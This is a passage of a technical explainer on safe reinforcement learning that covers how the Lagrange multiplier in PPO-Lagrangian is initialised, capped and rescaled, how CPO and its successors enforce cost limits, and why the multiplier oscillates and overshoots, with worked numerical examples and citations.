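A very slow multiplier can leave the policy over the cost limit for much of training. Suppose the right value is 6, training starts at zero and cost stays 15 above the limit until the multiplier gets there. This takes 12 iterations at a rate of 0.035, but 1,143 at a hundredth of that rate. Those 1,143 iterations are about 23 million steps, which is most of a 35-million-step run. Stooke and colleagues make the same objection to the convergence proofs, saying that a slow multiplier may allow many iterations over the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

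### Where should the multiplier start?

Libraries and papers start the multiplier at different values. SafePO's example uses 0.001, and Spoor and colleagues use 1. OmniSafe's documentation warns that a large starting value or learning rate for the multiplier may lead to low reward, while small ones may lead to constraint violations.

In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) found that success depended heavily on the multiplier's starting value. They trained a simulated robot to carry kitchen objects to a target location without displacing anything else. Averaged over five training runs, PPO-Lagrangian agents delivered the object in 30.8% of test episodes when the multiplier started at 1, and in none when it started at 15.

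This is partly because the limit in this experiment was zero, and the cost was the total distance by which other objects had moved, which cannot be negative. Discounting does not change this, because an object must move away before it can move back, and the earlier movement counts for more. Measured cost was therefore never below the limit, so dual ascent could never lower the multiplier, even for an agent that started at 15. With a limit of 25, a multiplier that started too high could come down, so the result may exaggerate how much the starting value matters in general.

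Penalising an agent before it has learned the task is risky even when the penalty weight is fixed. Ni and colleagues also trained agents from scratch with a fixed penalty of 15. Most of these runs failed because the robot picked up the object, collected the reward for doing so, and ended the episode about seven steps later, before it could disturb anything. When they trained agents without a penalty for 20 million frames and then added the fixed penalty for another 25 million, the agents delivered the object 80.1% of the time. They delivered it without disturbing anything 46.5% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the better PPO-Lagrangian version.

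Starting the multiplier near zero has a similar effect to this two-stage schedule, since the agent learns the task first and the penalty grows gradually. But the early policies are nearly unconstrained. With SafePO's starting value and Adam steps of 0.035, the multiplier needs 29 updates to reach 1, the point where cost has as much weight as reward. At 20,000 steps per update, the agent would take 580,000 steps to get there. This is harmless in a simulator but could be unacceptable for a physical robot.

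### Caps and other forms of the multiplier

If no policy can meet the limit, or the agent hasn't found one yet, the multiplier rises at every update. When the multiplier is 99, reward has only 1% of the weight, and the agent may lose its ability to do the task. Many implementations therefore set a ceiling. Once the multiplier reaches it, the method is the same as a fixed penalty, so a ceiling below the value needed to meet the limit can leave cost far above that limit, as in the CarCircle and DroneCircle results described earlier.

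Engineers can also avoid the $\max$ by training an unrestricted number $x$ and computing the multiplier from it.

In log-space, $\lambda = e^x$, so an update that adds $\eta_\lambda(\hat{J}_C - d)$ to $x$ multiplies $\lambda$ by $e^{\eta_\lambda(\hat{J}_C - d)}$. In the worked example, this factor is $e^{0.525} \approx 1.69$, so a multiplier of 2 becomes 3.38 and a multiplier of 0.01 becomes 0.0169. This suits problems where nobody knows the right multiplier to within a factor of a thousand, but it changes large multipliers by large amounts.

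The softplus form, $\lambda = \log(1 + e^x)$, behaves like the log-space form when $\lambda$ is small and like the ordinary additive rule when $\lambda$ is large.

Both forms can be slow to recover from a long period under the limit. Suppose $x$ has fallen to $-10$, which makes the multiplier about 0.00005, and cost then jumps to 15 above the limit. With steps of 0.525, $x$ needs about 19 iterations to get back to zero. The ordinary rule would start from $\lambda = 0$ and reach 0.525 in one iteration. A lower bound on the multiplier fixes this but adds a small permanent penalty. Wang and colleagues use a log-space multiplier with lower and upper bounds, and start it at the lower bound.

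A softmax form trains the weights on reward and cost directly, keeping them positive and making them sum to 1. With one constraint, the weights are $1/(1+e^x)$ for reward and $e^x/(1+e^x)$ for cost. This is equivalent to using the log-space multiplier $\lambda = e^x$ and dividing by $1 + \lambda$. Stooke and colleagues suggest a similar method, in which the controller sets the cost weight $u = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$ directly, but they leave experiments with it to future work.

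### Removing the units of reward

The right multiplier scales with the rewards, so its starting value and learning rate must scale with them too to give the same training run. For example, if Adam still raises the multiplier by 0.035 per update when every reward is 10 times larger, the multiplier takes 10 times as many updates to reach the right value.

Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient at each update. They multiply it by

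$$\beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla J_R \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert}$$

the ratio of the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. If the reward gradient has length 30 and the cost gradient has length 3, $\beta$ is 10, and at $\lambda = 1$ both pull on the policy equally hard. Stooke and colleagues tested this on a Safety Gym navigation task with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without rescaling, the three training runs differed dramatically. With it, they were nearly identical.

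The rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit is loosened is then $\lambda\beta$, rather than $\lambda$ alone. When the limit is active at the best policy, the reward gradient balances the weighted cost gradient, so $\lVert \nabla J_R \rVert = \lambda\beta\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert$. Since $\beta = \lVert \nabla J_R \rVert / \lVert \nabla J_C \rVert$, this gives $\lambda = 1$ whatever the limit is.

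This makes 1 a natural starting value for the multiplier. Spoor and colleagues rescaled the gradients in all their runs, but the fixed multiplier that met a given limit still varied between tasks. Noise is a likely reason, since a gradient estimated from a small sample has some length even when the true gradient is close to zero. Noise can also make $\beta$ very large or erratic when costs are rare, so Spoor and colleagues smooth it with a moving average.

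### Several constraints

With several constraints, each cost has its own limit $d_i$, critic and multiplier $\lambda_i$. The combined advantage becomes

$$A = \frac{A^R - \sum_i \lambda_i A^{C_i}}{1 + \sum_i \lambda_i}$$

and dual ascent updates each multiplier from its own measured cost. Suppose the action from the worked example also saves energy, with an energy advantage of $-0.3$ and an energy multiplier of 0.5. Its combined advantage is $(1.2 - 1.0 + 0.15)/3.5 = 0.1$, so the saving makes the action more attractive than it was before.

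The simpler alternative is to combine all the costs into one. Ray and colleagues do this in their experiments. A step has a cost of 1 if anything unsafe happens, and the limit of 25 applies to the total. This needs only one cost critic, but the agent can then offset more of one hazard with less of another. If the designer would not accept that trade, for example between hitting people and knocking over vases, each type of cost needs its own limit.

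OmniSafe's documentation lists the difficulty of handling several costs among the drawbacks of Lagrangian methods. If two limits conflict, their separate multipliers rise together and the weight on reward shrinks towards zero, even though neither limit is hard to meet alone.

### Violations during training

The policy can exceed the cost limit while PPO-Lagrangian trains it. The multiplier responds only to costs that have already occurred, and it usually starts too low to prevent them. Step 5 doesn't check whether the new policy will exceed the limit. PPO's clipping restricts how much the policy changes, but a small change in the policy can cause a large change in cost, for example if a robot starts passing just inside a hazard instead of just outside it.

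This is a serious gap for some uses. Stooke and colleagues argue that a safe agent must avoid hazards throughout learning, and they formulate the problem with a cost limit on every policy during training. Ray and colleagues record the average cost per step over all of training, because a run with thousands of collisions can still produce a safe final policy.

Training can also end with a policy that exceeds the limit, because measured cost may still be swinging around $d$ when the run stops. Spoor and colleagues found enough variation between repeated runs that a method could meet the limit on average while individual runs broke it. They ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. This would give some margin, but practitioners would still have to choose its size, and they could only tell whether it was enough by measuring the finished policy's cost.

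## How does constrained policy optimization differ?

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) builds the cost limit into each policy update. It predicts how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then makes the change that adds the most predicted reward while keeping predicted cost within the limit. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted a method that would keep cost within the limit throughout training, which dual ascent does not guarantee.

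### The trust region

CPO's predictions come from episodes that the current policy, $\pi_k$, has already run, so they are reliable only for policies that behave much like it. CPO therefore confines each update to a trust region, an idea it takes from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. Both measure the distance between two policies by KL divergence. In state $s$ this is

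$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)[s] = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}$$

The divergence is zero when both policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. CPO averages it over the states that the current policy visits and keeps the average below a bound $\delta$, which Achiam and colleagues set to 0.01. If an agent with two actions takes the risky one 20% of the time, one update within this bound can raise that to just under 26%.

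### Solving for the step

Let $x$ be the change in the policy network's parameters. CPO solves

$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top H x \le \delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of predicted reward and $b$ is the gradient of predicted cost. CPO estimates both from the reward and cost advantages. The current excess over the limit is $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$, which is negative if the policy is within the limit. The Fisher information matrix $H$ describes how strongly small parameter changes alter the action probabilities, and $\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x$ approximates the average KL divergence.

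The network may have thousands of parameters, but the problem has only two constraints, so its dual has only two unknowns. One is the multiplier $\lambda$ on cost, and the other, $\mu$, is a multiplier on the trust region. (Achiam and colleagues write $\nu$ for the first and $\lambda$ for the second.) Together they give the step:

$$x = \frac{1}{\mu}\,H^{-1}(g - \lambda b)$$

With a single cost, the dual has an exact solution. Write $u = g^\top H^{-1} g$, $v = g^\top H^{-1} b$ and $w = b^\top H^{-1} b$. If the best step for reward alone would break the limit, then

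$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{u - v^2/w}{2\delta - c^2/w}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{v + \mu c}{w}$$

Otherwise $\lambda$ is zero and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. CPO computes $\lambda$ from the current gradients and the current excess at each update, without using earlier values of $\lambda$.

Suppose a policy has two parameters and a cost limit of 25, with $g = (40, 30)$ and $b = (50, 0)$. Only the first parameter affects cost. $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.005$, so the trust region is a circle of radius 0.1.

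| Measured cost | Multiplier | Step | Predicted reward change | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | (0.08, 0.06) | +5.0 | 24 |
| 22 | 0.35 | (0.06, 0.08) | +4.8 | 25 |
| 25 | 0.8 | (0, 0.1) | +3.0 | 25 |
| 28 | 1.25 | (−0.06, 0.08) | 0 | 25 |
| 35 | none | (−0.1, 0) | −4.0 | 30 |

When the policy's cost is 22, the best step for reward would raise it to 26, so CPO moves less along the first parameter and more along the second. When the cost is 28, CPO uses a multiplier of 1.25 immediately, whereas dual ascent would take several iterations to reach that value.

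In the last row, no step inside the trust region brings the cost down to 25. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers predicted cost as far as the trust region allows:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\;H^{-1} b$$

The linear and quadratic approximations are not exact, so CPO checks each proposed step with a backtracking line search. It recomputes the predicted cost and the KL divergence for the new policy without the approximations, and shortens the step until both are acceptable. The search uses only the batch that CPO has already collected.

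### The worst-case bound

Even without sampling error, predicted cost can be wrong, because CPO evaluates the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visited. A robot that turns left slightly more often may end up in a corridor full of hazards that it rarely saw before. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on this error. If an update solves the trust-region problem exactly, before any linearisation, the new policy's cost satisfies

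$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon_C = \max_s \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{k+1}}[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)]\,\bigr|$$

$\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage measured against the old policy. It would be zero if the policy had not changed.

The factor $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator makes the bound very loose for long horizons. The table uses $\delta = 0.01$ and assumes the cost of each step is at most 1, so the discounted cost cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

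| Discount $\gamma$ | Bound on the excess | Highest possible cost | $\epsilon_C$ at which the bound reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$ | 100 | 0.071 |
| 0.995 | $5{,}600\,\epsilon_C$ | 200 | 0.036 |
| 0.999 | $141{,}000\,\epsilon_C$ | 1,000 | 0.007 |

Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ in their experiments. Suppose the risky action in some state costs 1 more than the safe one, and an update raises the risky action's probability from 20% to almost 26%. Then $\epsilon_C$ is at least 0.058, and the bound allows an excess of more than 300 on a quantity that can't go above 200. The true error is usually much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that.

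If every step were ten times shorter, $\sqrt{\delta}$ and $\epsilon_C$ would both shrink about tenfold and the bound about a hundredfold, but training would take roughly ten times as many updates. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that is guaranteed to stay within the limit, given exact estimates, but they don't use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

### The 2017 experiments

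Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of task with simulated robots. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs. Their main baseline used dual ascent with the same trust-region steps as CPO, so the comparison isolates how each method sets the multiplier.

CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit and kept it close. The dual-ascent baseline usually met the limit by the end of training but often over- or under-corrected before then. With a four-legged robot on the Circle task, the baseline's cost was roughly acceptable until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and cost spiked. Achiam and colleagues argue that learning a new skill can raise the correct multiplier faster than dual ascent can adjust its own. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept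 a simpler robot within the limit but could substantially reduce its reward.

With a fixed penalty instead, the four-legged robot incurred very high costs at a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward at a weight of 5.

Achiam and colleagues did little tuning of the baseline, trying two learning rates for its multiplier and reporting the better one. On most tasks, they also added a term to the constrained cost for both methods. This term was the probability, according to a learned model, of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and it gave a safety margin and an earlier warning. CPO came close to meeting the limit without it. In later benchmarks, CPO did less well against PPO-Lagrangian.

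### Where practice departs from the theory

CPO estimates $g$, $b$, $c$ and $H$ from a finite batch. For the humanoid robot, each batch had 50,000 steps, or 50 full episodes of 1,000 steps, and the cost limit was 10. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 15, the average over 50 episodes would have a standard error of 2.1, about a fifth of the limit.

This noise directly affects the multiplier. In the two-parameter example, suppose the true cost is 25 but the batch average is 22. The multiplier drops from 0.8 to 0.35, and CPO takes a step that raises the true cost to 28. With dual ascent at a low learning rate, one such batch would barely change the multiplier.

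CPO also doesn't correct for repeated prediction errors. Suppose the real cost after each update is always 2 higher than predicted, perhaps because new policies keep reaching more dangerous states. If the limit is 25 and the current cost is 27, CPO takes a step predicted to reduce the cost to 25, but the cost stays at 27. This can repeat indefinitely. A multiplier that carries over between updates would keep rising until the cost fell to the limit. But carrying it over also makes dual ascent overshoot, so neither rule is clearly better.

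Errors in the cost critic affect the direction of the step as well as its length, because $b$ depends on the cost advantages. If the critic fails to predict an upcoming cost, $b$ and the recovery step may both point the wrong way. The line search won't detect this because it uses the same advantages. CPO detects the problem only when the next batch has a high measured cost.

CPO is also sensitive to errors of scale that PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier can compensate for. It adds $b^\top x$ to $c$, so both must be in the same units. An implementation that measures $c$ without discounting but computes $b$ from discounted advantages will miscalculate how far each step moves the cost.

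With the two more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues found that setting the trace parameter for cost to 1 made CPO substantially overestimate the size of the cost gradient and take unsafe steps. They used 0.5 instead (0.92 worked almost as well), and kept 0.95 for reward. Overestimating the gradient is dangerous because it makes CPO's corrections too small. Suppose the policy has a cost of 28, and CPO estimates $b$ as $(100, 0)$ when it is really $(50, 0)$. CPO then moves only half as far along the first parameter as it should, and cost falls to 26.5 instead of 25.

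### Successors

Most successors keep the idea of a local constrained problem and change how to solve it.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) takes the best step for reward first, then projects the result onto the set of policies that meet the predicted limit. At a cost of 22 in the example, it would step to $(0.08, 0.06)$ and then back to $(0.06, 0.06)$, for a predicted gain of 4.2 compared with CPO's 4.8, but it needs no separate recovery step. At a cost of 35, the projection would bring the predicted cost down to 25, but would move the policy about twice as far as the trust region allows.

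Recovery steps are especially a problem when the limit is zero, because CPO then ignores reward whenever it can't reach zero cost in one update. *SB-TRPO* (2025) requires each update to achieve only a fraction $\beta$ of the largest available cost reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives CPO. In the last row of the example, CPO cuts cost by 5 and loses 4 reward. With $\beta = 0.6$, the step would cut cost by 3 and lose no reward, which seems like a good trade unless the current policy is so dangerous that reducing cost quickly matters most.

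According to *CSPO* (2026), C-TRPO instead adds a constraint term to the divergence that measures distance between policies, so that its trust region contains only safe policies. It still needs a recovery step if the current policy is unsafe.

Other successors reduce or avoid the computation that $H$ requires. FOCOPS, a first-order method, finds the best action probabilities without regard to the network, then trains the network to match them with ordinary gradient steps. It goes back to a multiplier that carries over between updates. *KFCPO* (2025) keeps second-order steps but approximates $H$ layer by layer using K-FAC. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs has 4,096 weights, so its block of $H$ has about 16.8 million entries. K-FAC replaces that block with two 64-by-64 matrices, with 8,192 entries in total.

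Another group of methods adds a barrier or penalty to the objective and trains with PPO. IPO uses a logarithmic barrier that grows without bound as predicted cost approaches the limit, while P3O penalises only predicted cost above the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) smooths the abrupt start of P3O's penalty by adding a small incentive for staying below the limit. The incentive levels off so that the policy doesn't become too conservative, but its size needs tuning. On two simulated robots, a setting of 0.5 kept cost within the limit and earned reasonable reward, whereas 0.1 earned more reward but often exceeded the limit.

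In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combine a penalty with a trust region and train with first-order steps. They compared their method, FCPO, with CPO on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. FCPO earned more reward on all eight and met the limit on six, while CPO met it on four. The largest relative gap in reward was on a swimming robot, where FCPO earned 147 at a cost of 19 and CPO earned 39 at a cost of 27.

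Sun and colleagues trained the evaluated models with one fixed random seed and varied the seed only in testing, so their results don't show how much performance varies between training runs. The reported results for CPO and P3O on the CarCircle task are also identical to the last digit, which is probably a copying error.

### Second-order steps and language models

Sun and colleagues found that calculations with the Fisher matrix $H$ made CPO's training 22–32% slower, which is tolerable for small robot policies. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ would have $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. CPO avoids storing it by using the conjugate gradient method to approximate $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ from products of $H$ with single vectors. But each product takes roughly as much computation as another forward and backward pass, so ten iterations for each of the two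 gradients would add about twenty such passes per update. The method also keeps about four working vectors the size of the model, or 112 GB at 32-bit precision.

Melo, Abate and Gal (2025) judge in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* that even K-FAC would need too much memory for models with billions of parameters. For example, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one of the output layer's two K-FAC matrices would have $10^{10}$ entries and take up 40 GB.

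PPO is much simpler, and according to the survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025), it performs comparably to TRPO in large-scale applications, so there is little reason to use second-order steps.

Two methods use curvature in language-model training with less computation, but neither enforces a cost limit. Melo and colleagues estimate curvature for the last layer only and use it to drop the tokens most likely to destabilise an update, usually fewer than 8% of them. They still train the model with first-order steps. On mathematical reasoning, their method was up to 30 times as sample-efficient as GRPO, a standard algorithm for training language models, run at its usual cautious settings. *Compression Trinity* (2026) presents a second-order optimiser that approximates and compresses the curvature to fit in memory.

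*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to using CPO itself. It pairs a cheap language model with an expensive one to answer questions. After each round, a policy accepts one of their answers or starts another round, up to four in total. The objective is to minimize spending, and the constraint is a reliability target. Like CPO, the method solves for the multiplier and computes the step with conjugate gradients. It cut spending by up to 30% compared with other cost-aware methods.

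But the policy they trained is a network with three layers of 64 units, and the language models' weights stayed fixed. No one appears to have published a CPO run that updates the weights of a large language model.

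## Why does the multiplier oscillate and overshoot?

The multiplier responds to the cost of past policies, and the policy responds to past values of the multiplier, so each adjusts to something that has already changed. This can keep both oscillating even when every cost measurement is exact, and delay and noise make the oscillations larger.

### A cycle that never settles

In the earlier two-action example, the risky action has reward 10 and cost 1, the safe action has reward 4 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 0.2. The better action changes when the multiplier crosses 6. Suppose the policy always switches to the better action immediately, the multiplier's learning rate is $\eta_\lambda = 1$, and the multiplier starts at 5.9.

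| Round | Multiplier | Action | Reward | Cost | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | risky | 10 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 6.7 | safe | 4 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | safe | 4 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 6.3 | safe | 4 | 0 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 6.1 | safe | 4 | 0 | 5.9 |

After five rounds the multiplier is back at 5.9, and the cycle repeats forever. The agent takes the risk in one round out of five, which is exactly the permitted 20%, and its average reward is 5.2, the best possible under the limit. But the policy is wrong in every round, because it takes the risk either always or never instead of with probability 0.2.

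The agent keeps switching between extremes even with a smaller learning rate. At $\eta_\lambda = 0.1$ the multiplier appears to converge, staying between 5.99 and 6.07, but the agent still takes the risk every time in one round and never in the next four.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplier's best response to the policy is just as abrupt, jumping from zero to the largest allowed value as cost crosses the limit. Dual ascent moves the multiplier toward this best response in small steps, but the multiplier can settle only when cost equals the limit.

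*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in a problem with more than one decision. An agent moves between a central area and two regions, and must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible in the centre. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability everywhere. But if both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the centre whenever it can, and if one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region permanently. When both equal 1, every policy scores the same. In training, the policy switched between never staying in the first region and always staying there, while the time spent there averaged the required third.

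Not every problem cycles like this. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that if only one policy is best at the right multiplier, the policies approach that policy as the multiplier converges. But they expect ties for the best policy to be common, because the best policy in a CMDP often has to randomise.

### Average iterate and last iterate

Many convergence proofs for these methods apply to the average of all the policies in a training run (the average iterate), not to the final policy (the last iterate). The average policy is a mixture that picks one of the saved policies at random before each episode and follows it to the end. In the two-action example, a mixture of the five policies in the cycle takes the risk 20% of the time and is optimal.

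*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why hardly anyone deploys such a mixture. First, it requires storing every intermediate policy, which would mean 1,750 networks for the 1,750-iteration runs of Spoor and colleagues. Second, the mixture meets the limit only on average over the random choice of policy, so any one saved policy may far exceed it. Averaging the networks' parameters is no substitute, because the resulting network does not generally behave like the average policy.

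People normally deploy the last iterate, and in the cycle it has either no cost or five times the allowed cost, depending on when training stops. Lu and colleagues show a standard method oscillating this way on a two-action problem. In the experiments in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), the standard method's final policy also exceeded the limit.

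Existing proofs about the last iterate apply to modified algorithms, under conditions that are hard to meet. Some require the algorithm to nearly solve the reinforcement learning problem between multiplier updates, and others assume that an episode can start in any state. Lu and colleagues list several results that need on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$ policy-gradient evaluations to reach accuracy $\epsilon$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many. Their own method needs roughly $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, or about 11 times as many for half the error, but the proof covers only policies stored as tables or computed from fixed features. None of these proofs covers the final checkpoint of an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian run with a neural network.

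### What zero duality gap guarantees

The multiplier can oscillate and overshoot even when there is no duality gap. Altman proved that the gap is zero for a broad class of problems. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove it for continuous states and actions under three conditions: rewards and costs are bounded, some policy keeps cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), and the designer allows every possible policy, including randomised ones.

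The main step in the proof is to show that for any two policies and any choice of weights, there is a third policy whose expected reward and expected cost are the weighted averages of theirs, using the same weights for both. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, so its curve has no points that a multiplier would miss.

A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly, so a second theorem bounds the resulting gap. Suppose the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of 0.01 in every state. With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a multiplier of 1, the gap is at most 2, while total reward can reach 100. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use are less flexible than this. Many networks output only the mean and spread of a bell curve, which cannot represent an even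 mixture of swerving left and swerving right.

The gap also reappears if the limit must hold across a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive when the transition probabilities are uncertain and zero when they are known.

Even with no duality gap, the theorem covers the problem's value but not the policy. Paternain and colleagues prove that dual ascent reaches a multiplier whose dual value (the highest achievable $L$ for that multiplier) is close to the best reward under the limit. In the two-action example, a multiplier of 5.9 gives a dual value of 5.28, close to the correct 5.2, but the best policy for that multiplier still takes the risk every time.

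### The update as an oscillator

Real policies change gradually and do not switch in one round. Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, showed that gradual updates can also oscillate, and Stooke and colleagues brought their analysis to reinforcement learning. Let $x$ be the policy's parameters, $f(x) = -J_R$ the quantity to minimise, and $g(x) = J_C - d$ the excess over the limit. If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, gradient updates give

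$$\dot{x} = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha\, g$$

The dots are rates of change over training, and $\alpha$ is the multiplier's learning rate relative to the policy's. Differentiating the first equation with respect to time gives

$$\ddot{x} = -\bigl(\nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g\bigr)\dot{x} - \dot{\lambda}\,\nabla g$$

and replacing $\dot{\lambda}$ with $\alpha g$ gives

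$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g \nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring, which pulls the policy towards the limit from either side. The middle term is the friction, or damping. (The derivation treats the limit as an equality, so it applies while the multiplier is above zero.)

Without damping, the policy is still moving when it reaches the limit, so it overshoots, like a weight on a spring. Platt and Barr define a total energy, which in this notation is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\dot{x}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2} g^2$, and show that it changes at the rate $-\dot{x}^\top A \dot{x}$. If $A$ is positive definite, any movement reduces the energy, and the system settles at the limit as long as the parameters stay bounded.

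The damping depends on how the reward and cost curve. Reward adds damping when each further change in the policy brings less extra reward than the one before. Cost adds damping, in proportion to the multiplier, when it rises increasingly steeply, as crash risk may do with speed. Curvature in the other direction makes the damping negative and amplifies the swings. A neural network policy's reward and cost can curve either way, so $A$ is not guaranteed to stay positive.

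In the two-action example, reward and cost are straight lines in the probability $p$ of taking the risk, so there is no curvature and therefore no damping. The Lagrangian is $5.2 + (6 - \lambda)(p - 0.2)$, and the oscillator equation becomes $\ddot{p} = -\alpha(p - 0.2)$, whose solutions oscillate around 0.2 forever. Platt and Barr saw undamped oscillations when they applied their method to a decoding task with a linear objective. They proved that the method always converges for quadratic objectives with piecewise linear constraints.

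With finite step sizes, the swings can grow. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyses a Lagrangian of this form when the policy and the multiplier update simultaneously. In the two-action example, simultaneous updates with a step size of 0.1 for both increase the distance from the solution by about 0.5% per update, or 37% over each cycle of 63 updates, until $p$ reaches 0 or 1. If the policy and the multiplier update alternately, the distance neither grows nor shrinks in the long run.

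As an example with some damping, suppose the policy has one parameter, cost rises by 1 for each unit of it, and reward has a constant curvature of 0.2. Training starts at the policy with the highest reward, where cost is 10 above the limit and the multiplier is zero. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 or less, cost falls to the limit without crossing it. Cost falls to 1.6 below the limit before turning back at $\alpha = 0.04$, and to 7.3 below at $\alpha = 1$. In this simple setting, a slower multiplier overshoots less, as the two-timescale theory suggests.

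### Accumulated error

Until it hits zero, the multiplier equals its starting value plus the learning rate times the sum of all past excesses (cost minus the limit). It therefore keeps rising while cost is above the limit, even if cost is falling, so the penalty is strongest when cost reaches the limit and there is no excess left to correct. The multiplier then starts to fall, but the policy remains under a heavy penalty until cost has been below the limit long enough to cancel the earlier excess.

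For example, suppose the limit is 25, $\eta_\lambda = 0.035$, and cost stays at 100 for the twenty updates the policy needs to learn how to avoid the hazards. Each update adds $0.035 \times 75 = 2.625$, so the multiplier rises from 0 to 52.5, where reward has less than 2% of the weight. Suppose a multiplier of 2 would have been enough. If cost then drops to zero, each update subtracts only $0.035 \times 25 = 0.875$, and the multiplier needs about 58 updates to get back to 2. At 20,000 steps per update, the policy is too cautious for more than a million steps.

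If the cautious policy still had a cost of 15, each update would subtract only 0.35, and the return would take 145 updates.

In this example the multiplier was above 2 after the first update. It gained the remaining 50 units during the delay before the policy responded, a buildup that control engineers call integral windup. The overshoot is therefore roughly the learning rate times the excess times the length of the delay.

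With Adam's steps of about 0.035, the multiplier would reach only 0.7 in the same twenty updates, so there would be nothing to unwind.

### Delay and noise

Delay makes the cycle larger. In the two-action example, suppose the policy responds to the multiplier from three rounds earlier. Each cycle then lasts 20 rounds, in which the agent takes the risk four times in a row and then acts safely for 16 rounds. The multiplier swings between 5.3 and 8.5, four times the range without the delay, although the average cost is still exactly 0.2.

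Calvo-Fullana and colleagues measured such a delay in their problem with two regions. The first region's multiplier passed 1 around episode 382,000 of a 400,000-episode run, but the policy switched only around episode 390,000. The multiplier kept growing during those 8,000 episodes, so the agent violated the constraint for longer than an agent that could switch immediately would have.

The multiplier can also lag behind the policy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, consider this lag the root of the instability. When the policy's safety changes quickly, the penalty is too weak at first and then overshoots. They study methods in which a neural network gives each state its own multiplier. These methods oscillate more because an overshoot in one state spreads to similar states that may be safe.

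Noise in the cost estimate also accumulates in the multiplier. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30 and each update averages 20 episodes, the standard error is 6.7, which moves the multiplier by about 0.23 at $\eta_\lambda = 0.035$. Over 100 updates, the multiplier would typically drift by about 2.3 if the policy did not respond. In practice, the policy responds, and the resulting change in cost pushes the multiplier back, but only after the policy has trained with a penalty based partly on noise. Averaging cost over several earlier batches would reduce the noise but add delay.

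### Oscillation in measured training curves

Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations, or overshoot that took a long time to settle, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried with the ordinary multiplier update. In one task, a four-legged robot had to press buttons under a cost limit of 200. Cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, and the multiplier lagged cost by a quarter of a cycle. A multiplier that keeps a running total of the cost above the limit would lag by exactly this much, which is good evidence that the oscillator model at least partly describes deep reinforcement learning.

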